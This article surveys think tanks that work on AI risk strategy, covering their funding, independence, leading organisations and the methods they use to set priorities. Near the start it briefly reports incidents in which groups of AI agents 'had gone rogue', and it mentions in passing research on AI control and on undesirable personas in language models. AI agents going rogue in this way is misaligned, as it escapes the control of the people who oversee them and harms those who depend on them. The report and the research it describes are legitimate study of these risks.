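# Strategy think tanks on AI risk: how they choose ideas, advise decision-makers and try to avoid bad recommendations

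## What a strategy think tank on AI risk does

A strategy think tank on AI risk studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence as one connected problem and advises governments, AI companies, funders or researchers on what to do differently. One example is the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit. On 30 September 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should step in to slow the race between the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He cited estimates that each company uses around half of its computing power for AI research and development, and argued that cutting that share to something like 10% would slow the race and free capacity for customers and for safety research. He also asked for much more openness. After several incidents in which groups of AI agents had gone rogue, the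 outside evaluator METR got six days on OpenAI's premises and could investigate only one of the incidents.

This advice concerns who should act and in which direction, not how an engineer could build a safer model. It rests on a view of the whole problem, including how fast AI is improving, what the companies want and what a government can check. A narrower body could have proposed the same cut, but a strategy think tank also has to explain why the cut matters more than the other things Congress might do. The label "strategy think tank" is not standard. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University group that has since closed, called the broadest version of the work "macrostrategy", the study of how present actions connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. In *Macrostrategy research*, a guide for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours says the field still has no agreed name.

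Most of these groups exist to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would therefore count. The groups worry that such a catastrophe could come from superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every task. Companies hope to build superintelligence by having AI systems do AI research, and Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that they will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028.

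Strategy think tanks on AI risk are part of the wider field of AI governance. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, defines the field as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. The review sorts the field's work into three kinds, which clarify the problem, identify who could act and by what means, or recommend what to do. It found more organised writing on the problem than concrete proposals.

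An early precedent for this approach is the RAND Corporation, which began as a research project for the US Army Air Forces in the 1940s. In the early 1950s the Air Force wanted to know where to put its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND studied bases, aircraft, tankers and a Soviet attack as one system, a method RAND called systems analysis. Their 1954 report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, changed the question to how the bombers could survive a first strike.

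### From values to implementation

In 2019, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson described the steps from an ideal to an action in an article that also made the case for founding their organisation, Convergence Analysis. The top level is values research, which is roughly ethics. It concerns what people should want, and it yields a high-level goal such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research is "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". It produces a plan made of smaller goals, for instance a division of effort between AI and other dangers according to how likely each is and how soon it might arrive. Tactics research is about how to reach one of the goals in the plan, and implementation is carrying out the work. Fact-finding about the world and work on better research methods contribute to every level.

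This scheme has little detail on the practical steps, and *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) adds more. Between tactics and implementation, it places policy development, which turns a plan into a precisely worded request that a named body could adopt. Next comes advocacy, which involves choosing who should make the request, to whom and when. Civil servants or company staff then carry out the policies that are adopted. These later steps involve less solitary thinking and many more meetings, because somebody has to find out who has authority over a policy and what those people care about. They also affect whether a strategy succeeds, since one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless even if the strategy behind it is sound.

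Rozendal and colleagues argue that the upper levels matter because people who skip strategy still follow one they haven't examined. Their example is the unspoken rule that when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it. Following that rule can backfire, since a clumsy approach to the wrong official may make a government less willing to listen later. They concluded that strategy deserved priority until the field knew which actions help and which do harm.

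The argument depends on having time. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that the nearer human-level AI is, the stronger the case for acting on a best guess, but in 2019 they were reluctant to assume it was near. That reluctance is harder to defend now, because if Kokotajlo's odds are roughly right, a plan that needs a decade of refinement will come too late.

### Less racing, step by step

The aim of reducing racing between AI developers shows what each level produces. Developers and the countries behind them hurry because each fears that another will get there first, which leaves less room for safety. Someone who wants to minimise existential risk therefore has a reason to want less racing. That conclusion follows from values and a little economics, but it leaves open which actions to take.

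The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives advice at the level of strategy. It is a long scenario, addressed chiefly to the American and Chinese governments, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Announcing *AI 2040* in July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a recommendation and not a prediction. In their story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the two governments don't act decisively. The scenario gives readers a direction and an order of events. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared it to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly put politics and greed aside. That would be a fair criticism if *AI 2040* were a forecast, but it is weaker when applied to a goal.

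Tactics came four weeks later. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing the frontier", that is, for controlling when more capable AI arrives. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, spent most of a week working out how the United States could do it alone. They offered four options, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

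- A temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety work, with auditors inside the companies to check. That would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, so auditors would not need to judge what counts as safety, and a company would gain little by hiding ordinary research there.
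- A limit on the models that may automate AI research, perhaps only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk itself, which independent assessors would estimate. The illustrative figure is less than 1% existential risk per month, an allowance that compounds to about 11% over a year.

The readers for this are people who design regulation, and the team presented the options as tentative.

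Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, did the policy development in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The paper responds to the same open letter with 23 measures for the US government in seven areas, including transparency, technology for verifying agreements, and diplomacy. Each measure had to pass five tests, one of which was that it should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. The team was not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so it mainly recommended preparation. Its aim was to make sure that the government could slow AI development if it had to, which is narrower than the original aim of holding off superintelligence until 2040. The team also does not fully share the convictions of the people who set that aim.

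Kokotajlo's Senate appearance is an example of advocacy. In five minutes, he reduced the four options to one request about computing power, with one number in it. Think tanks can also direct advocacy at companies. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees on international cooperation on AI risks.

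Legislators, regulators and the companies would have to implement the aim, and it has stalled at that stage. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that Washington and Beijing both refused when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American developers to pace the frontier. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says an AI bill could probably win the 60 of 100 senators it needs to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto from a president who opposes pacing would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, which he thinks is not possible at today's level of concern unless the bill is weakened. He thinks narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft, have a better chance.

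Work on policy and advocacy can also change the strategy behind it. Clarke notes that advocates learn things in meetings that lead to a policy being redrafted, and that researchers benefit from asking early whether their work could ever lead to something politically feasible. The AI Futures Project reconsidered part of its own strategy over the summer. *AI 2040* puts an international agreement before any serious domestic regulation. Within a month, after the employees' letter and a week spent on the practical options, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and expand abroad later, partly because slower American companies would leave Chinese ones with less to copy or steal.

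### Where the borders run

A technical safety laboratory works on the AI systems themselves. Redwood Research, for example, mainly studies how to control AI systems and how to align them, which means making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Yet 80,000 Hours lists Redwood among the places to do macrostrategy, because its staff also write about which approach suits which level of political will. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt is also a co-author of *AI 2040*. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which is concerned with suffering on a vast scale, does both technical and strategy work. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes two strands of research that year, one on how undesirable personas emerge in language models and one on how to get AI systems to avoid catastrophic conflict.

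Single-issue policy groups start lower on the chain. A group that works only on chip exports, or only on liability law, can do excellent work without asking whether its issue matters most. The category is loose, though. The Institute for Law & AI specializes in law, but it also published the survey of the entire field that supplied the definition of AI governance above.

Campaign groups start with a settled conclusion and count the people they reach. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in little over a year and a coalition of over 110 UK lawmakers. Kokotajlo, by contrast, told Semafor that *AI 2040* was meant as careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he expected its clumsy framing to annoy a lot of people. The difference is one of emphasis, however. Forethought, an Oxford group that 80,000 Hours considers the clearest current example of AI macrostrategy,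 describes its mission as researching what to do "and encouraging people to act". People also move between advocacy and research. Thomas Larsen, lead author of *AI 2040*, founded an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy, and worked at a technical institute before joining the AI Futures Project.

General think tanks cover AI as one subject among many, or AI risk as one part of security. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace takes no institutional positions on public policy and says so in a notice attached to work such as Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A strategy think tank usually does have a position, because its purpose is to produce one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, founded in 2019 according to its *Annual Report 2025*, studies the security implications of new technologies.

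GovAI is the hardest to classify. It calls itself a think tank, and its agenda runs from labour markets to military AI. Much of this is ordinary work for a policy institute, but GovAI also studies speculative problems that policymakers may face later. The affiliates on its staff page include people at Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### The main organisations in late 2026

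Most of these think tanks are young and small. Forethought started in mid-2024 and grew out of an older foundation with a similar name. The encyclopaedia entry *AI Futures Project* dates that group to October 2024. Convergence Analysis described itself in 2024 as a research non-profit and think tank. It had nine people that year and published 20 articles, according to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*.

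China has two notable organisations, Concordia AI and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise and publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Its work also includes engagement with the United Nations and unofficial talks between experts, according to Oxford AIGI's staff profile *Kwan Yee Ng*. CnAISDA is a network with no roots in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many Western groups grew. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks among CnAISDA's founders.

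| Organisation | Founded | Size | Main product | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Oxford) | 2024 | 13 staff | Research papers on the transition to superintelligence | AI think tanks, companies, policymakers, the public |
| AI Futures Project (US) | 2024 | 7 staff | Scenarios: *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* | Policymakers, AI companies, safety researchers, the public |
| Convergence Analysis | By 2019 | 9 people (2024) | Scenario research and governance recommendations | Regulators, researchers, the public |
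| GovAI (Washington and London) | 2016 | 60 people, fellows included | Policy research, bespoke analysis, fellowships | Decision-makers in government and industry |
| Concordia AI (Beijing) | – | – | Annual report on AI safety in China; risk-monitoring platform | Policymakers and AI developers, Chinese and foreign |
| CnAISDA (China) | 2025 | Network of institutions | Exchange on AI safety among members and with foreign experts | Chinese institutions and foreign counterparts |

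ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes the shortage of independent Chinese groups mainly to money and law. China's 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and private donors have funded almost no independent work on AI safety in China, so people who would like to do it full-time mostly end up in other jobs.

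## How these organisations are funded, staffed and kept independent

Western groups have more potential donors than Chinese ones, but for much of the field's history there were only a few. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) owed its start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, who in 2005 gave Oxford University more than £70 million, then the biggest gift in the university's history. A small part of the money let the philosopher Nick Bostrom hire a few people for three years, according to Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it was surprising FHI ever started. Academic funders like research with a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these.

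Martin's money did not cover everything. FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it joined an EU project on the ethics of human enhancement, writing the papers the project required while trying to keep time free for the questions its members cared about. It published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg concedes that a fair number may have served the grants more than the mission. Hiring had the same problem, because candidates had to make sense to outside academics on the appointment panels. Sandberg quotes a comment from those years saying that without unrestricted money, FHI had to seek academic grants, which led to less relevant work, and private donors could then look at that work and decide not to give.

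A company's money could also set the topic. The reinsurer Amlin paid for research into whether insurers created a new danger by all relying on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later passed it on to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. His figures for the main grants are these:

| Source | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
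| Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Founding and running the institute |
| Martin's school at Oxford | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76m | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | Grants to FHI researchers |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2m | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
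| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m | Unrestricted expansion |

Martin's school, Amlin and private donors provided FHI with about £4.2 million up to 2016, roughly 60% from the school and 20% from each of the others. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made a grant three times as large, which let FHI choose its own topics. FHI expanded its work on AI and biological risks, started a two-year programme for young researchers and grew to around 40 staff.

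Staff at Bostrom's FHI did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals fell over time, but in return they accepted insecure jobs. It was nearly impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and took chances on people who might not work out. Sandberg reckons that maybe 30% received an extension. He thinks the short contracts favoured people who loved the work over careerists, though they must also have put off good candidates who needed a steadier income. University rules also meant that FHI could hardly ever appoint a senior person from a discipline outside philosophy, and Sandberg says that the rules' demands for a conventional academic background kept out some people from under-represented groups.

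FHI tried to start new subjects and let others take them over. Its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. AI Impacts, which collects expert forecasts about AI, grew out of a project at FHI. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to build up FHI's work on AI governance, and his team became its largest. In 2021 the team left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

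### The break with Oxford

FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI also outgrew the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and work with companies and charities, but the faculty's procedures slowed this down. Staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and they jokingly named a unit of effort, the "Oxford", after this.

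In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. A donor offered to pay for FHI to extend its Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world, but Oxford's bureaucracy made the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

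In January 2023, Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He released it with an apology after learning that a critic was about to publish it. Oxford suspended him during its investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Meanwhile, his senior colleagues had discussed appointing a chief executive, moving to a college or to the physics department, and leaving Oxford altogether, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

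Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email played no part. In its public statement, the university said only that it regularly considers how best to organise research. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* noted that the faculty had never publicly explained the earlier freeze.

The first success Sandberg lists is that FHI worked on subjects before they were fashionable and stayed with them. It also mixed disciplines and hired administrators who understood its purpose and often joined in the research. He counts among the failures that FHI put too little effort into university politics, sent several messages to other parts of Oxford that were badly received, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

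Two former colleagues are more critical of the leadership. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were minor: staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and for putting his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

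Nearly all of this account comes from FHI's side, since the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough. Still, Sandberg and the critics agree that FHI neglected its host, and none of them says that it ran out of money. GovAI is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since it came out of the same faculty but left three years before the closure and still exists.

### Three other kinds of organisation

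The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) shared a faculty with FHI, and Ough cites it as a comparable body that had survived there because it was less eccentric and easier for academics to recognise. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private philanthropists, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, so a single funder supplied half of its starting money. Its researchers published in peer-reviewed philosophy, economics and psychology journals and held 20 workshops, and junior economists went on from GPI to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Despite this conventional academic output, GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason. Money had become tighter and a director had resigned, but neither fact is enough to explain the closure.

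Forethought, a small independent group, names FHI and GPI among its predecessors. It does not answer to a university faculty, but it has to raise its own money. On its *Donate* page, Forethought asks the public for gifts that are tax-deductible in three countries and offers a separate route for American gifts above $100,000. The page includes praise from a researcher at Google DeepMind, an officer at the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, and a former Open Philanthropy adviser who now works at Anthropic. Forethought also advises staff at leading AI companies on risks it has identified. In a field this small, the people who vouch for a group may well work for a funder or for the companies it writes about, and leaving a university does not remove that source of pressure.

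Washington policy groups work closest to the decisions and seem to have the least secure income. The Center for AI Policy, Thomas Larsen's former organisation, lobbied Congress for strong safety laws. It was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it could operate for only 30 more days. It had ten employees and about $150,000, and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Green-Lowe saw no sensible way to shrink it, because it had only two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees and subcommittees.

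A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting a new employee, but only about one hour raising the money for that person's salary. Then funding fell by more than half. He lists eight funders who turned the center down in 2025, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. None gave him a specific criticism. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the center was not a good use of money.

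The center was partly to blame for its closure. It had hired too fast and put some people in unsuitable jobs, and two early team members had left over its direction. Any careful funder might have noticed these problems. The remark about third parties is more troubling, because the eight refusals are weaker evidence if the funders were sharing opinions with one another. A separate dispute over how far donors should prefer research to lobbying also affected the outcome.

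### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, though nobody has published its exact share. It recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the two organisations as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at about a twentieth of what donors spent on climate risk in 2023, which was roughly $9–15 billion. That implies something like $450–750 million for AI safety, most of it presumably for technical work and training, with strategy think tanks getting a small part.

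The same article argues that the field needs funders besides Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see how much more valuable technical safety work had become, and is glad that a smaller fund was already paying for some. Good Ventures also declines some grants that its advisers consider excellent, such as grants to certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. It has loosened these limits somewhat and now considers right-of-centre policy work and macrostrategy case by case. The source of funding matters more in policy than in, say, delivering medicines, because the people a group hopes to persuade will look at who paid for its work. A right-leaning group therefore benefits from right-leaning donors, and a group that works on European law benefits from European ones.

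Coefficient Giving says it can usually point other donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. It is promoting its services to donors, but it is also admitting that one foundation's preferences leave good projects unfunded.

The best-known alternative is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It backed the Center for AI Policy when most other funders would not. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, when few people made grants in AI safety. It is now shutting down, and a new fund devoted to AI will replace it. *Closing the LTFF* explains that other grantmakers now run large programmes in the same areas, and that some funders are working out how to spend billions of dollars.

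Much of the new money may come from AI company employees who get rich from their shares when the companies go public. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many of them to spend on politics and fears they will find only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington, most of which share one approach. Giving too visibly to too few groups invites a backlash, and donors who dislike the existing groups may keep their money.

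Leicht's example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have applied the strongest state rules on frontier AI nationwide and given more support to the federal AI standards centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht openly liked the draft, which readers should allow for, but his main point holds even if the groups were right about the bill. They had all chosen the same reasonable strategy, so a politician who cared about safety but disagreed with them about state laws had no other group to turn to. He wants donors to build groups with different politics before the money arrives.

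He is discussing lobbying groups and political committees, which spend far more than think tanks do. But the same donors could easily make a few think tanks much larger too. FHI's informal habits suited a handful of people but caused trouble when it had 40, which suggests that organisations do not always grow well.

### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics argued that this network steered attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms, and that the rules it favoured could suit leading AI companies with ties to the same funder. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of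 Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president.

The reporting on a narrow circle of donors may have helped to narrow it further. A reader who works in government relations commented under Green-Lowe's appeal that such coverage had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. The reader did not know whether it had influenced the center's funders.

*AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that in 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The theory behind such accusations is that frightened legislators will write rules that a rich company can afford to follow but its smaller rivals cannot. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards and planned to back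 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Later that year safety groups made the accusation themselves, calling the Trahan–Obernolte draft industry capture because it would have overridden state laws.

Anthropic defended its gift by saying that vast resources had gone to organisations that oppose such safeguards. The known sums support this claim. Leading the Future, a committee backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, about six times Anthropic's gift. Pigman adds that Public First Action claims to have public opinion on its side, and in polls Americans do broadly favour safety measures. People with large stakes in AI are paying for both sides of the argument, so it is hard to identify a single industry position.

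The crude form of the charge also fits badly with what some strategy think tanks recommend. Kokotajlo's proposal to the Senate, for example, would sharply limit AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic. A critic could answer that limits on everyone protect whoever is already ahead. That worry is fair for expensive licences, but less so for a cut that falls hardest on the two leading companies.

Funders can also exert influence without giving orders, because they choose among applicants and will tend to choose people who see the AI companies much as they do. This subtler version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Another commenter on the appeal wrote that most big funders have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do, so a group that is good at slowing AI down will struggle to raise money. The commenter was not confident that this explained the center's trouble and pointed out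 that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded groups that want to slow AI, including the center. The center's hiring mistakes are a simpler explanation for the refusals. But a bias of this sort would be hard to detect, because it would mainly affect groups that never got started and so left no record.

### Keeping a distance from funders

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Asterisk, the magazine that published Ough's history, says in the middle of the article that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's biggest donor, so readers can take that into account. Practice is looser in politics, where Public First Action may keep its donors anonymous. Disclosure does not remove bias, and it can give opponents material for an attack.

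Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to help grantees diversify their funding. Having several donors protects a group if one of them changes its mind, but it guarantees less independence than a reader of the group's accounts might expect. Besides Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant sums to AI safety, and donors who take the same advice may stop giving in the same year.

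Editorial independence means funders have no say over the conclusions a group publishes. A written promise helps, but the length and terms of a grant probably matter more. Sandberg concluded from FHI's history that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is more useful than a large sum. An organisation with several years of income can publish something its donors dislike and still have time to find new ones. Doing so would have been a serious risk for the Center for AI Policy, which had one month of reserves.

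Some groups could go further and refuse all money from AI companies. FHI's contract with Amlin shows why they might, since the insurer paid FHI to study insurance and FHI did so. The rule is easy to apply to money from the company itself, but harder to apply to private gifts from an Anthropic engineer who has sold shares, or to grants from a foundation that holds a stake in the company. If Leicht is right about where new funding will come from, a think tank that also refused those gifts would turn down much of the money available.

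## How they decide which questions and ideas to pursue

A think tank with unrestricted funding still has to choose what to work on, and it gets little feedback on its choices. A company can use its profits to judge whether its strategy works, but nobody has a similar measure for a plan to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called its agenda "opportunistic", meaning that FHI would pick questions that analysis could advance and whose answers would most help humanity find its way. Sandberg remembers that FHI regularly discussed how to set priorities and understood that many worthy topics were best left to other people or to the future. In 2016 FHI put a three-part test on its website, usually shortened to importance, neglect and tractability. A question had to be critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected,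 and FHI had to have some idea of how to get an answer or at least a useful new insight.

FHI's history fits the test only loosely. Around 2010 it moved away from the ethics of human enhancement, although academic and public interest was still strong, because it judged that the field was likely to matter much less than AI or global catastrophes. FHI came to AI less methodically. Its members had discussed the danger for years, but AI became a core topic only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew much longer than planned. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller. He found out how deep the problem went by writing about it, and could not have learned that beforehand from any test.

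According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016), FHI believed it had a comparative advantage in AI strategy and expanded that work. It also drew up "top funding ideas" for donors who wanted to improve the long-term future, and presented these ideas to a large foundation, some major donors and a government agency. For 2017 it planned more research on scenarios in which AI arrives unexpectedly soon. Yet the three conditions leave out urgency. They also assume that progress on an important question will do good, though Bostrom had argued two years earlier that this can be very hard to know.

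### Considerations that reverse a plan

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) defines a crucial consideration, for someone with a fixed standard of value, as a fact or argument that radically changes the expected value of a high-level subgoal, such as faster economic growth or more money for a technology. He illustrates this with a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away in order to walk faster, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the earlier fine-tuning is worthless.

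Several crucial considerations can follow one another and point in opposite directions, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. His example, partly borrowed from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because terrorists or armies could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
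3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't fund it, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it, because nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer.
6. Oppose it, because superintelligence should come first. Superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not remove the danger from superintelligence.
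7. Don't oppose it, because opposition would alienate scientists whose help matters more. Befriend them and push for safeguards.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the ladder ends there. He thought such ladders were rarer in private life because billions of people have already tried to have a healthy family and a decent career, and we can learn from their results. Someone trying to improve the long-term future has no such record.

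He suggested working out whether the world would be better with more or less of a few broad quantities before asking how to change them. A useful quantity has to be concrete enough that people can tell whether an action raises it, and they need good reasons to think that raising it is good. "Expected value" is too abstract to be useful in this way, while the number of people in a room is easy to count but there is no good reason to think a higher number is better. In 2014 he tentatively guessed that computer hardware and AI should advance more slowly, and that the leading AI developer should be years ahead of its rivals so that it could slow down for safety without losing its lead. He couldn't tell whether faster economic growth was good or bad. By the same reasoning, a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for Oxford's computer science department may have made the world slightly worse,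 because the main effect could be faster progress in AI.

Uncertainty about the size of a project's effect is usually less serious than uncertainty about its sign, meaning whether the project does good or harm. A donor who overestimates a good project wastes some money, but mistakenly funding a harmful one causes harm that grows with the donation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". Rozendal and colleagues quoted that passage at the start of their case for strategy research.

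Advice on the 2026 proposals to slow AI development depends on how many of their effects an analyst considers. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would ease the race between them, which is good. It might also let Chinese developers catch up, which could be bad. But Lifland and colleagues pointed out that slower American companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal. An analyst who stops at the second effect will advise the opposite of one who also considers the third.

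Ladders are also an argument against strategy research, because if the next step could reverse the conclusion, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the step where the researchers happened to stop. Bostrom admitted he had no clear answer. He recommended avoiding irrevocable actions, looking for the missing considerations and changing plans less than a striking new argument seems to justify, since another may soon follow. He also suggested building civilisation's ability to think wisely about such questions, which should help whatever the answers are. Most of this advice favours waiting, which has drawbacks.

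### When it pays to find out first

A simple example shows how much it can matter to learn whether a policy would help or harm before adopting it. Suppose a new rule for AI companies would do 10 units of good with probability 0.6 and 10 units of harm with probability 0.4. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a study first showed whether the rule would help or harm, the government would adopt it only in the good case, which would raise the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

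Suppose a rule is certain to do good but might be worth either 2 or 18. The government should adopt it in both cases, so learning its exact value matters only if the same effort could go into something better. Information has value only when it could change a decision, and learning whether a rule does good or harm is more likely to do that than learning how much good it does.

However, the chance to act may disappear during the study. If that happens with probability *d*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *d*). Acting now is worth 2, so waiting is better only if *d* is below two thirds.

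That assumes a perfect study. If the study gives the right sign with probability *r*, the government will adopt a good rule with probability *r* and a bad one with probability 1 − *r*. Following the study is then worth 6*r* − 4(1 − *r*), or 10*r* − 4. The case for waiting weakens quickly as the study gets less reliable:

| Chance that the study is right | Value if the chance to act survives | Waiting wins if *d* is below |
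|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 2/3 |
| 80% | 4 | 1/2 |
| 70% | 3 | 1/3 |
| 60% | 2 | Never |

Short timelines raise *d*. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated all their research by the end of 2028, 27 months after his Senate testimony. If the chance to act ends when that happens, and the risk of it happening is the same every month, a perfect study would be worth waiting up to about three and a half years for. The limit falls to 27 months for a study that is right 80% of the time, and to about 16 months for one that is right 70% of the time.

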